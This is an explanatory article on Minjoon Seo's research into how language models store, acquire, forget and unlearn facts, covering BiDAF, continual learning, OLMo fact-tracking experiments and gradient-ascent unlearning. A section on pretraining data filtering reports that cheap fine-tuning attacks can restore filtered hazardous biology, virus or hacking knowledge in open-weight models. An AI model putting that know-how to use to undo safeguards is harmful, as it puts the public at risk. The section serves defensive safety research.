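# Minjoon Seo on knowledge unlearning and how language models acquire facts

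## Minjoon Seo's career, and where language systems keep facts

Minjoon Seo is a computer scientist who studies how language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn facts and how developers can later change or remove those facts. He directs the Language & Knowledge Lab at KAIST, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology. A model trained on a large part of the web picks up outdated facts along with current ones, as well as some private or dangerous material, and developers can't delete any of it the way they would delete a line from a file. Seo's group has produced a 2022 method for making a trained model forget chosen text and a 2024 study of how models acquire facts during training.

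Seo earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering and computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and worked as a software engineer at Oracle before starting graduate study at the University of Washington. Hannaneh Hajishirzi and Ali Farhadi supervised his doctorate. His student page (Seo, 2016) lists several early papers on diagrams and geometry problems. According to The Org, a site of company staff profiles, he finished his doctorate in 2020, two years after joining the South Korean internet company NAVER as a research scientist and manager. He moved to KAIST in 2021, and the news page of its LK Lab names seven founding members from that year. He also advised Twelve Labs, a video search company, and became its chief scientist in January 2023.

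Seo's present rank at KAIST is unclear. His own undated biography says "Assistant Professor", while his profile on Underline, a site that hosts conference talks, has "Associate Professor" in the heading and "Assistant Professor" in the biography. A March 2026 paper still lists KAIST as his affiliation. Wowtale (2026), a news site for Korean startups, reports that he also co-founded Config in January 2025 and is its chief executive, and that the company raised $27 million in a seed round led by Samsung Venture Investment. According to TechRound's *Samsung, Hyundai and LG Just Showed You Where Robotics Is Heading*, Config collects, cleans and structures motion and sensor data that manufacturers use to train the models that control their machines, but makes no robots itself.

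Seo's biographies and the lab's news page list interests and papers but contain no position on AI risk, so readers have to infer his views on it from the papers. Seo describes his interest as how systems can encode, access and produce knowledge, and gives an external memory and a language model as examples of where to encode it. His papers cover both, as well as an earlier setup in which the system receives the relevant passage with the question.

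### Predicting the next token

A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. It uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "Dante was born in", a model might give "Florence" a probability of 0.20 and "Italy" 0.10, and divide the remaining 0.70 among tens of thousands of other tokens. The model computes these probabilities using its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Large models have many billions of them.

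Researchers usually work with the logarithm of the probability. The natural logarithm of 0.20 is about −1.61, and the value rises towards zero as the probability approaches 1. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which soon becomes too small to handle. Its log probability is a sum:

log p(x₁, …, xₙ) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

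Training reduces an error, or loss, which is the same log probability with its sign flipped. If the text does continue with "Florence", the loss on that token is 1.61. Gradient descent calculates whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. After one such step, the model might give "Florence" a probability of 0.25, for a loss of 1.39. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, repeats this step over a very large body of text. Training on "Dante was born in Florence" makes the last token more likely but doesn't mark the sentence as a fact, and the change is spread across parameters that also help to predict other text.

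### Facts in a passage

The system Seo built as an intern at the Allen Institute for AI in 2016 did not have to hold facts in this way, because it was given a paragraph containing the answer to each question and only had to pick out the right words. This task is called machine comprehension. Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues (2016) named the system BiDAF in *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension*. It had about 2.6 million parameters and took about 20 hours to train on a single graphics card.

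Suppose the paragraph contains "Dante was born in Florence in 1265" and the question is "Where was Dante born?" BiDAF first turns each word of both texts into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the word's spelling, its general meaning and its neighbours. It then scores every paragraph word *t* against every question word *j*:

S(t, j) = w · [hₜ ; uⱼ ; hₜ ∘ uⱼ]

Here hₜ and uⱼ are the vectors of the two words, ∘ multiplies them entry by entry, the semicolons join the vectors end to end, and w is a vector of weights the system learns in training. The scores form a table with a row for each paragraph word and a column for each question word.

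Attention means taking a weighted average using such scores, and BiDAF does so in two directions. From paragraph to question, it converts each row of the table into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average the question vectors. This gives each paragraph word its own summary of the part of the question closest to it. The summary for "Florence", for example, might draw mostly on "where". From question to paragraph, BiDAF keeps only the highest score in each row, converts these scores into weights over the whole paragraph, and averages the paragraph vectors into a single vector, weighted toward words that match something in the question. It attaches both results to the vector of each paragraph word. Further layers process the combined sequence and give each position one probability of being the start of the answer and another of being the end. The training loss is the negative log probability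 of the correct start and end.

Seo and colleagues tested BiDAF on SQuAD, a set of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles in which each answer is a stretch of text from a given paragraph. On the public leaderboard of December 6, 2016, twelve BiDAF runs combined matched a human-written answer exactly on 73.3% of the test questions, the best result at the time. A single run scored 68.0%, just behind a Microsoft system at 68.4%. A simple statistical baseline scored 40.4%.

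The experiments in which Seo and colleagues removed one component at a time are now more interesting than those outdated scores. Without attention from paragraph to question, exact matches on the development questions fell from 67.7% to 57.2%; without attention from question to paragraph, they fell to 63.6%. These are single runs, but the first drop, of about ten points, is large. Much of the system's accuracy depended on comparing each word of the paragraph with the question, which Seo's next design no longer did.

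### Facts in an index

BiDAF has to be given a paragraph and must process it again for every question, so searching a million paragraphs would mean processing all of them each time. In *Phrase-Indexed Question Answering*, Seo, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2018) proposed a version of the task in which one encoder turns each candidate phrase in a document into a vector without using the question, and another encodes the question alone. The system can therefore compute all the phrase vectors in advance and store them in an index. When a question arrives, the system only has to encode it and look up the phrase that fits best.

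The constraint reduces accuracy because the vector for "Florence" is computed before anyone asks a question, yet it has to suit "Where was Dante born?", "Which city did Dante come from?" and every other question that this mention of Florence answers. Seo and colleagues found that their first systems were reasonably accurate but fell well short of systems without the constraint, and they opened a public leaderboard to invite others to close the gap. The shortfall is unsurprising given the BiDAF experiments, since the constraint rules out the word-by-word table of scores. The index also grows quickly, since a paragraph of 100 words contains 955 phrases of up to ten words.

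*Learning Dense Representations of Phrases at Scale* (2020) presents a later model of this kind, DensePhrases. It indexes every possible phrase in a collection and finds the answer by maximum inner product search, which picks the phrase whose vector has the largest inner product with the question vector (the sum of their entry-by-entry products). The phrase encoder is trained on reading-comprehension questions to distinguish right phrases from wrong ones, and is then kept fixed while it fills the index. After that, only the question encoder is trained further, which reduces the mismatch between training and use and lets the system adapt to a new subject area without changing the stored vectors.

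An index is easy to correct. If a document changes, its owner encodes only that document again and replaces its vectors. To remove a document as a source of answers, the owner deletes its vectors.

### Facts in the parameters

A pretrained model has no such entries to swap. In *Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models*, a paper from Seo's group and LG AI Research, Jang, Ye and colleagues (2021) illustrated the problem with T5, a Google model pretrained on web text from April 2019. T5 could not complete a sentence about who won the 2020 US election. A model of that age would also place the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo at Juventus after his 2021 move to Manchester United. Jang and colleagues set three aims for any update: keep the facts that time does not alter (such as Barack Obama's birthplace), replace the ones that have changed, and add new ones.

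An obvious alternative is to leave the parameters unchanged and give the model up-to-date text with each question. Jang and colleagues objected that, in earlier studies, models still stated falsehoods when given the updated text, and larger models did so more often. Pretraining again from scratch is expensive, and it is unreliable because there may be far more old text than recent text that contradicts it. The remaining option is to continue pretraining on a small body of recent text. This risks catastrophic forgetting, in which the updates that make the new text more likely also disrupt parameters that older facts depend on.

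For the new text, Jang and colleagues collected 221,779 news articles, about 168 million tokens, or roughly 1/750 of the web text in T5's original training. They trained a T5 model with 737 million parameters on the articles, going through them four times. They tested it on sentences with a blank, such as "Dante was born in ___". Of these, 17,474 covered unchanging facts, 924 covered changed facts and 797 covered new ones. They compared plain continued training with five other methods. RecAdam keeps the parameters close to their old values, less strictly as training goes on. Mix-Review adds samples of the original pretraining text, in shrinking amounts. The other three methods freeze existing parameters and add new ones. LoRA adds small matrices in each layer, K-Adapter adds extra layers, and Modular adds a second, smaller copy of the part of T5 that reads the input. In these runs the freeze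 was only partial, and more than half of all parameters could still change.

Before any new training, the model filled 24.17% of the blanks on unchanging facts and 1.62% of those on changed facts. Afterwards the percentages of exact answers were these:

| Method | Unchanging facts | Changed facts | New facts | FUAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain continued training | 12.89 | 10.17 | 3.77 | 1.08 |
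| RecAdam | 13.20 | 12.55 | 4.02 | 0.84 |
| Mix-Review | 13.92 | 6.49 | 2.89 | 1.74 |
| LoRA | 16.58 | 12.77 | 4.52 | 0.55 |
| K-Adapter (two added layers) | 19.59 | 12.34 | 5.03 | 0.33 |
| Modular | 20.29 | 12.66 | 4.65 | 0.28 |

FUAR is a measure that Jang and colleagues devised for the trade-off. With a single round of updating it comes to

FUAR = points lost on unchanging facts / (points gained on changed facts + points gained on new facts)

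and lower is better. They interpret a value of 1 as one old fact forgotten for each fact gained. That is a loose reading, because the calculation uses percentage points, and one point stands for about 175 of the unchanging facts but only nine of the changed ones. The ranking of the methods is still informative. Plain continued training cost the model nearly half of the unchanging facts it had been able to state, and Modular about a sixth. Mix-Review belongs to a family of methods that does well in other kinds of continual learning, yet it had the worst ratio, with the fewest updates and additions of all. This fits the worry about old text outweighing new.

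Even the best method got only about one in eight changed facts exactly right. This is partly because the test was strict. It required exact answers, which averaged 9.4 tokens for changed facts, compared with 1.3 for unchanging facts.

The model forgot more when it trained on the same articles repeatedly. When Jang and colleagues trained it on a tenth of the articles eight times over, plain training lowered its score on unchanging facts to 11.86%, below the score after the full run, with only a fifth of the training steps. The score fell further, to 9.40%, when they split the same articles into two successive periods, as a developer who updates a model regularly would have to. The methods that add parameters reduced these losses, but they make the model larger with each round. Modular adds 36 million parameters each time, so ten years of monthly updates would add nearly six times the size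 of the original model.

*TemporalWiki* (2022) was the lab's next benchmark on the subject. According to *TiC-LM* (2025), a later benchmark that expands on it, TemporalWiki consists of the differences between four consecutive snapshots of Wikipedia and of Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database of structured facts. A developer trains the model on only these differences, then tests whether it gives the current facts. Most of each snapshot repeats the previous one, so this avoids retraining the model on a great deal of the same text.

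### Facts that change while the model reads

By 2026 Seo's group had returned to studying facts in a system's input text, this time in texts as long as novels. In *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) fed texts to 14 models in pieces of about 2,000 tokens and asked the same questions after each piece, keeping the models' parameters fixed. One set of texts was synthetic, with about 1,200 questions; the other came from 39 novels, with 870 multiple-choice questions. The correct answer to a question changed an average of 4.7 times over a text.

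The models averaged 39.4% correct on the synthetic texts and 57.5% on the novels. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did best on the synthetic texts with 66.3%, and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the novels with 76.7%. On the questions whose answers changed most often, the averages fell to 33.3% and 53.0%. So Jang and colleagues' 2021 objection that fresh text does not guarantee a correct answer still held for much stronger models.

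Kim and colleagues looked more closely at four of the models and found that they both failed to update answers and changed them needlessly. Just after a right answer had changed, the models switched to the new one 38.1% of the time and stuck with a wrong answer 21.1% of the time. Nothing had changed at 94% of the points where the models were questioned, but there they switched to a wrong answer 32.1% of the time. Reasoning at length before answering raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on the synthetic texts from 43.2% to 56.2%. The gain came from catching changes it had previously missed altogether, while lapses after it had found the right answer became slightly more common.

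Retrieval did not solve the problem either. Kim and colleagues gave the models a system that selected the 30 most relevant earlier pieces in place of the full text, and average accuracy barely changed. Gemini 3 Pro dropped from 66.3% to 51.3% on the synthetic texts. Their explanation is that a text with many updates contains many closely related pieces, which makes the right ones hard to pick out, and that a question often needs several of them at once. Accuracy also declined as the texts went on, most of all in the synthetic set, where a model that misses the evidence for a fact usually won't see it again.

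## How a model gains and loses a fact during pretraining

In 2021, Jang and colleagues compared a model before and after a whole round of training, which shows how many facts it lost but not when or how. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), another team from Seo's lab, followed individual facts from one training step to the next.

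The team chose OLMo because they could resume its pretraining. Its developers had published copies saved during pretraining, the training text in its original order, and the internal state of the optimizer, which adjusts the parameters. The team could therefore restart pretraining partway through and change only the few sequences where they inserted new passages. They did this with models of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, starting from copies trained on about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens.

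### An invented government of Mars

The team had GPT-4 write 120 passages about things that don't exist, so that the inserted facts would be new to OLMo. One passage describes the fortieth government of Mars, in which Prime Minister Zorgon devolves power to 50 provinces. The model trained on 40 of the passages once, 40 ten times in identical words, and 40 ten times in a different wording each time, with the repeats 100 steps apart. Each step used a batch of 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens. The insertions stopped after 1,000 steps, and the model trained on ordinary text for another 1,500.

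Each passage came with 15 probes, for a total of 1,800. Each probe was a sentence whose ending the model had to predict. Five probes copied sentences from the passage, such as the one stating that Mars "underwent significant political reform under Zorgon's leadership", with the last two words as the target. Five paraphrased those sentences and kept the same targets. The last five tested composition, the ability to combine information from several sentences. For example, the Mars passage mentions a diplomatic initiative with the moon Deimos and, in the next sentence, describes the initiative as an effort to build interplanetary ties. To complete the probe, the model has to name the moon involved in the effort to build such ties.

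Chang and colleagues recorded the log probability of each target, written ℓ(q) for a probe q. OLMo's optimizer blends each update with those of the preceding steps, so the effect of a passage takes several steps to appear in full. They therefore looked for the highest value within 50 steps of each encounter. Effectivity is the rise to that peak:

E(q, i) = ℓ(q) at the peak after encounter i − ℓ(q) just before encounter i

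Retainability is the share of the total gain that remains t steps after the last peak:

R(q, t) = [ℓ(q) at t steps after the last peak − ℓ(q) before the first encounter] / [ℓ(q) at the last peak − ℓ(q) before the first encounter]

Suppose the log probability of "Zorgon's leadership" is −9 before the model has seen the passage, −6 at the last peak and −7.5 some time later. The total gain was 3 and half of it remains, so retainability is 0.5.

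### Small gains that wear away

The log probability jumped after each encounter and then fell as the model trained on other text. Repeated encounters still raised it over time, because the model kept part of each gain until the next encounter. The jumps were largest on probes of exact wording, smaller on paraphrases and smallest on composition. Passages repeated word for word produced bigger jumps than reworded ones on all three kinds of probe, but the model lost those gains faster, and by step 2,000 the two groups had reached similar levels.

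Effectivity was higher in the 7B model than in the 1B model, but it did not grow with earlier pretraining. A copy trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more from a passage than one trained on 170 billion. This remained true when the team gave all the 7B copies the same learning rate, the setting that controls how far each step moves the parameters. Chang and colleagues suggest that models trained on more text know more because they have been exposed to more facts more often, not because they have become faster at learning them.

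Forgetting was fast at first and then slow. Plotted against the logarithm of time, retainability fell roughly along a straight line:

R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a · log₁₀(t₂ / t₁)

The decay constant a was 0.25 for the 7B model at 500 billion tokens of pretraining, when tested on exact wording after identical repeats. This means the model loses about a quarter of the original gain with each tenfold increase in steps. The fitted line reaches zero at 10^11.02 tokens, which is about 105 billion tokens or 25,000 steps. By this line, the model keeps about 85% of the gain after 10 steps, 60% after 100, 35% after 1,000 and 10% after 10,000.

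With batches of 128 sequences instead of 2,048, the zero point fell to about 2.8 billion tokens. Most of this drop comes from measuring in tokens, since a small batch contains a sixteenth as many. Counted in steps, the zero point only fell from about 25,000 to 10,800. But a fact in a given body of text recurs after the same number of tokens regardless of batch size, so larger batches give the model fewer updates in which to forget it.

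### The learnability threshold

If the gain from a single encounter fades along the same line, a fact that appears once every 10 billion tokens still has about a quarter of that gain left when it next appears. The gains accumulate until the model can state the fact. If the fact appears only every 200 billion tokens, each gain vanishes before the next encounter, so the model never learns the fact, however long pretraining lasts. Chang and colleagues use the term "learnability threshold" for the longest interval at which gains can still accumulate, and they use it to explain why language models do badly on rare facts. With a threshold of 105 billion tokens, a model trained on 1.5 trillion tokens would not learn a fact that appears at even intervals fewer than about 14 times.

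The experiment doesn't test this directly. All the repeated passages came at the same interval of 100 steps, so no run compares facts on either side of the supposed threshold. The zero point is about 17 times the roughly 1,500 steps the team observed, and about 30% of the gain still remains on the fitted line at the end of that period. For the 7B model with full-size batches, the fitted zero points range from 72 billion to more than 1.1 trillion tokens, depending on the copy, the probe and the wording. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the real threshold may differ from these estimates and will vary with the number of related facts in the training text.

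A more basic problem is the shape of the curve. The paper calls the relationship a power law, but its equation describes a logarithmic decline. The difference matters because a power law, R = c · t^(−b), never reaches zero and so gives no threshold. A power law drawn through the fitted values at 100 and 1,000 steps stays within about two percentage points of the logarithmic fit from step 100 to step 1,500, but at step 25,000 it still leaves 16% of the gain. It fits badly before step 100, since at step 10 it would leave slightly more than the whole gain, while the logarithmic fit leaves 85%. But the threshold depends on the later part of the curve, and if forgetting follows a power law there, a model can still learn rare facts, though slowly.

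Chang and colleagues also use their results to explain why models improve when developers remove duplicate documents from the training text. Identical repeats favour exact wording over general knowledge of the fact, they argue, and the model forgets what it learned from them faster. The decay constants for the 7B model at 500 billion tokens support the claim about forgetting only with large batches:

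| Probe | Batch 2,048, identical | Batch 2,048, reworded | Batch 128, identical | Batch 128, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Paraphrase | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Composition | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The advantage of rewording also largely disappears in a separate set of small-batch runs with a constant learning rate. The identical and reworded groups contained different passages, so some of the original gap may come from the passages themselves. Removing duplicates may well help for the reason Chang and colleagues give, but these runs are weak evidence for that explanation.

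### What later studies confirmed and revised

Later studies also support the importance of frequency. *Hubble* (2025) presents models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters whose developers inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the pretraining text. How well the models memorized a text depended on how often it appeared relative to the size of the corpus, and they could forget texts that did not appear again. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) found that the frequency of a person, place or other entity in earlier training was the best predictor of whether a model would acquire or keep updated facts about it. Even facts about frequent entities were repeatedly learned and forgotten. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) reports that models that corrected more wrong answers also lost more right ones, and that no training configuration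 achieved large gains with almost no forgetting.

The finding that earlier pretraining makes no difference needs revising in light of later work from Seo's own lab. In *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) took copies of OLMo from different stages of pretraining, trained them further on biomedical abstracts and inserted invented passages from the collection Chang and colleagues had used. Later copies learned less of the new material and forgot more of the old. This doesn't strictly contradict the earlier result, since Kim and colleagues measured what remained at the end of a run on unfamiliar text, while Chang and colleagues measured the immediate jump on OLMo's usual mixture. Kim and colleagues explain that later copies draw on a narrower set of the vectors in which the model stores knowledge, so new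 facts keep overwriting the same vectors. When they artificially raised the activity of little-used vectors, the model learned more and forgot less.

There may also be a threshold with a different cause. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), Gu, Lyu and colleagues mixed synthetic biographies with web text. When biographies made up 20% of the mixture, a model with 70 million parameters recalled almost none of them, even after seeing each one about 3,000 times in 512 billion tokens. The average interval between encounters was about 170 million tokens, roughly a tenth of the shortest zero point that Chang and colleagues fitted for their much larger model, so forgetting between encounters is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Gu and colleagues attribute the failure to limited capacity, because a small model reduces its overall error more by using its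 parameters for web text. Above a critical share of biographies, or a critical model size, recall rises abruptly. One remedy was to drop some of the biographies at random and show the rest more often, which increased the total number the model memorized.

In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) studied how models learn to combine pieces of information by training small models on chains of random symbols. In everyday terms, a model might see that "Dante, birthplace, river" and "Machiavelli, birthplace, river" both lead to the Arno. This is evidence that "Dante, birthplace" and "Machiavelli, birthplace" are interchangeable, so if "Dante, birthplace, country" leads to Italy, the model can answer the same question about Machiavelli. In practice, a single shared context of this kind was not enough. Models learned combinations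 with many shared contexts much sooner than those with few, and stayed at chance on combinations with none. The amount of data needed grew with the number of symbols, and it grew at the same rate for a model about 20 times larger. Chang and colleagues connect this to rare facts, since a model may have seen all the parts of a rare combination and still have too little evidence to put them together.

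The 2024 study also never asked OLMo to generate the facts, so it does not show how log probability relates to what a model answers. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers wrote twenty facts into a model one after another. For facts that the model could no longer answer questions about, the original statement kept a median of 69% of its gain in log probability. Of the 327 wrong answers to questions about these facts, 225 contained material from a fact written later. A model that fails to answer may therefore still hold much of what it learned. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) likewise found that mixing in a share of the original training samples could reactivate knowledge that a model appeared to have forgotten.

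### Keeping hazardous knowledge out

If traces of a fact persist after a model seems to have forgotten it, developers have reason to keep dangerous material out of the training text. The learnability threshold suggests that this filtering need not be perfect, because a model could not accumulate a fact if the few remaining copies were far enough apart. This is an inference from the 2024 study, which does not discuss filtering, and it is at least as uncertain as the threshold. It also may not hold for larger models, which gain more from each encounter. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, larger models began to memorize biographies when these made up a smaller share of the training mixture.

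In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering on 6.9-billion-parameter models, which they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion came in a final stage with more instructional and specialist text. They used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 papers related to biological threats. Both filters kept documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 91% of the total. The stricter filter removed all the others. The milder one used a small classifier to recheck those in the final stage, which cut the share removed there from 9.36% to 4.96%. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

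The filtered models scored at about chance when they had to judge each answer to a biology question without seeing the alternatives, and they showed no clear loss of other abilities. O'Brien and colleagues then trained them on the biology papers for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, and found them more than ten times as resistant to this retraining as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid those safeguards but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. The filtered models could still use a passage containing the answer when the researchers put it in the prompt, so filtering offers little protection when a model can search for the missing information.

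Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on questions about hazardous topics fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%. They call this a 33% reduction because the margin above guessing shrank by a third. The unfiltered model knew little about these topics, so the test could not have shown a large drop. Choosing a filter is also hard. The classifier that did best on synthetic documents made the filter worse when added as a second check on real training text, and the model's score on the hazardous questions rose slightly.

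A filter can also remove parts of a document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens about medicine, which they used as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and filtering had a greater effect on larger models. On medical text, their largest filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the equivalent was about 1/30. Mislabeled text weakened the filter, though they could partly make up for a poor classifier by removing more text. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) instead trains separate modules for sensitive abilities, which the developer can then leave out. This method did about as well as filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters,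 but removed far more of the unwanted ability when only part of the sensitive text was labeled. Missed documents evidently matter, which counts against relying on the threshold to make up for an incomplete filter.

How long filtering protects a model depends on the attacker's resources. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a single retraining attack like those in *Deep Ignorance* costs about $50 in computing time. In their own experiments, they removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. Filtering damaged predictions about viral proteins more in the larger models and left predictions about other proteins almost unchanged. Further training on the missing virus families restored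 the lost performance, at a cost of $47 to $79 for the largest model. Such training presents the missing material many times in a short period, which, on Chang and colleagues' account, leaves little time for forgetting.

That price applies only if the attacker already has the right data. O'Brien and colleagues think obtaining it may be the main obstacle, and note that the biology papers and test questions they used came from a project that cost more than $200,000. Data on viral proteins may be much easier to obtain, since the sequences Maiwald and colleagues removed came from a standard research database.

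AI companies have disclosed little about their own filters. OpenAI said it had filtered hazardous biosecurity material from the pretraining data of an open-weight model, which anyone can download. But Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists shared filters for weapons-related text among its priorities.

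*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes a comparison that the Chinese company Moonshot published for its open-weight model of the same name. Moonshot removed security-related material from two later stages of training, but not from the initial pretraining. The share of software vulnerabilities that the model could exploit in an internal test fell only from 90.5% to 81.0%. Moonshot had kept the general coding tasks, and much of what a model needs for hacking is ordinary programming skill. O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering to work best on precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training text, and programming is a much broader skill.

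## Removing text from a trained model by gradient ascent

Developers filter text before training, but people usually ask a company to delete their data after the model has been trained. European data protection law gives them this "right to be forgotten". In 2021 the South Korean chatbot Iruda led to a privacy case after it produced real people's home addresses and bank account numbers. Retraining the model without the data would satisfy a deletion request, but it is far too expensive to repeat for each one. In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022), published at the language processing conference ACL in 2023, Jang, Yoon and colleagues, including Seo, proposed briefly training the model in reverse on the text to be removed. They called this knowledge unlearning. They claimed that it stopped a model from reproducing particular passages, a narrower aim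 than the ones other researchers later set for unlearning.

### When a text counts as forgotten

Unlearning uses the same loss as pretraining, the negative log probability of the text. It raises this loss by adding the gradient to the parameters instead of subtracting it, and requires no data except the text to be removed.

The developer also has to know when to stop, and for this Jang and colleagues used two measures. The first, extraction likelihood (EL), is their own. For a text x of T tokens, they prompt the model with the beginning, let it continue, and count how many runs of n tokens in its output also occur in the rest of the text. They do this for beginnings of every length from zero to T − n − 1 tokens:

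ELₙ(x) = [O(1) + O(2) + … + O(T − n)] / (T − n)

Here O(t), the overlap, is the share of matching runs after the model has read the first t − 1 tokens. For example, the text might be the six tokens "Anna Kim lives at 12 Elm", with runs of two tokens. With no prompt, the model writes something unrelated, so the overlap is 0. Given "Anna", it continues "Kim lives at the sea", and two of the four runs match, so the overlap is 0.5. Given either "Anna Kim" or "Anna Kim lives", it completes the address correctly, so the overlap is 1. EL is the average of these four values, (0 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) / 4, or 62.5%. The experiments used runs of 10 tokens (n = 10).

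The second measure, memorization accuracy (MA), came from earlier work. It gives the model the real text up to each point and checks whether the model ranks the real next token first:

MA(x) = number of tokens ranked first / (T − 1)

A text counts as forgotten when its extraction likelihood (EL) and memorization accuracy (MA) are both no higher than the model's averages on text outside its training data. Jang and colleagues calculated these averages from 10,000 such passages. For their largest model, the averages were 5.53% for EL and 34.02% for MA. The MA average is this high because about a third of the tokens are easy to guess even in unfamiliar text.

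This rule sets a maximum MA but no minimum. In one run on a single passage, MA fell to 3.0%, far below the level for unseen text. A score that low could itself reveal that the passage had been in the training data. Jang and colleagues chose not to test for this kind of leak, but later researchers did.

### Results on GPT-Neo

The experiments used GPT-Neo, a family of openly available models. From 15,000 training passages that are fairly easy to extract, Jang and colleagues drew 32 at random, each 200 tokens long, and applied gradient ascent until the group's average EL and MA met the rule. These are the averages of five such draws, before and after unlearning:

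| Parameters | EL (%) | MA (%) | Benchmark accuracy (%) | Dialogue score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 30.9 → 1.0 | 77.4 → 27.4 | 43.4 → 39.9 | 9.4 → 2.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 67.6 → 1.9 | 92.2 → 30.4 | 49.8 → 49.7 | 11.5 → 8.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 70.4 → 1.6 | 93.4 → 31.0 | 52.3 → 51.9 | 11.5 → 11.1 |

Benchmark accuracy is the average over nine tests of language, common sense and science. The dialogue score measures how closely the model's replies match human ones in four sets of conversations. On average, the largest model lost little on either measure, while the smallest lost most of its ability to converse. But the largest model's dialogue scores ranged from 8.9 to 13.0 across its five runs, and a developer answering a deletion request would get only one run.

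Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, also worsened on held-out text, from 10.4 to 17.9 in the largest model and from 17.8 to 578 in the smallest. Jang and colleagues suggest that gradient ascent spreads probability more evenly over the vocabulary but rarely changes which token is most likely. If so, benchmarks that only check the top-ranked answer would miss some of the damage.

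Seo and his coauthors compared unlearning with two other protections. The first was deduplication, which removes repeated passages before pretraining, and they used Meta's OPT models to represent it. OPT with 2.7 billion parameters had an EL of 25.6% on the same passages, well below the original GPT-Neo but far above the unlearned one. OPT also differs from GPT-Neo in its other training data, so deduplication may not account for the whole difference. Pretraining OPT took about four million times as much computation as unlearning. The second was differentially private decoding, which mixes the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution whenever it writes. It reduced EL to zero but lowered the largest model's dialogue score to 6.9, because it makes everything the model writes more random. A stricter comparison would use a model pretrained with differential privacy, a mathematical limit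 on how much any one person's data can affect the result, but no such model was public. In *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches* (2025), Saha and Sinha still listed a comparison with recent methods of this kind as missing.

When Jang and colleagues removed 128 passages at once, the largest model's benchmark accuracy fell to an average of about 44%, and to 34.8% in one run. Removing the same passages in four groups of 32, one after another, barely lowered accuracy. Later groups needed only one or two passes over the text, perhaps because they resembled the first, and the earlier groups stayed forgotten.

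The effect of unlearning also depended on the kind of text. After ten passes over eight sequences, the 1.3-billion-parameter model lost 0.4 points of accuracy when the text came from corporate emails and 4.5 when it came from patents. Court opinions did less damage than patents but were harder to remove, with extraction likelihood (EL) still at 12.1%. Removing computer code and lists of addresses generally did less harm than removing ordinary prose.

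Jang and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold depends on which unseen texts they choose, and that real attackers may do more than prompt the model with the start of a passage. They also cite a study of image models in which removing some people's data exposed the data of others.

### Ascent on random text

Unlearning sometimes improved a model. In the best run, the largest GPT-Neo's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage rose from 62.2% to 70.1%. Yoon, Jang and colleagues (2023) examined this effect in a follow-up from Seo's lab, *Gradient Ascent Post-training Enhances Language Model Generalization*. They applied at most 15 steps of ascent to OPT models, using one randomly chosen text per run and 300 runs for each model size.

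The dialogue score of the 2.7-billion-parameter model rose from 13.8 to 14.7, slightly above the 14.5 of an unmodified 6.7-billion-parameter model. Results on eight classification tasks were inconsistent, and the typical run made two of the three model sizes worse. Gradient ascent on computer code, which OPT had not been explicitly trained on, gave the most reliable gains, so the improvement doesn't seem to depend on erasing memorized text. Yoon and colleagues had to use validation data to choose the best step of each run, and going beyond 15 steps mostly made the models worse.

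### Why ascent can wreck a model

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, because the loss on a token grows without limit as the token's probability p approaches zero. In ordinary training, the loss falls to zero as p approaches 1. The gradient on a token's score, the number the model converts into a probability, is proportional to 1 − p, so it is about ten times larger when p is 0.001 than when p is 0.9. Ascent therefore pushes hardest on tokens the model has already stopped predicting, and this changes parameters the model also uses for other text.

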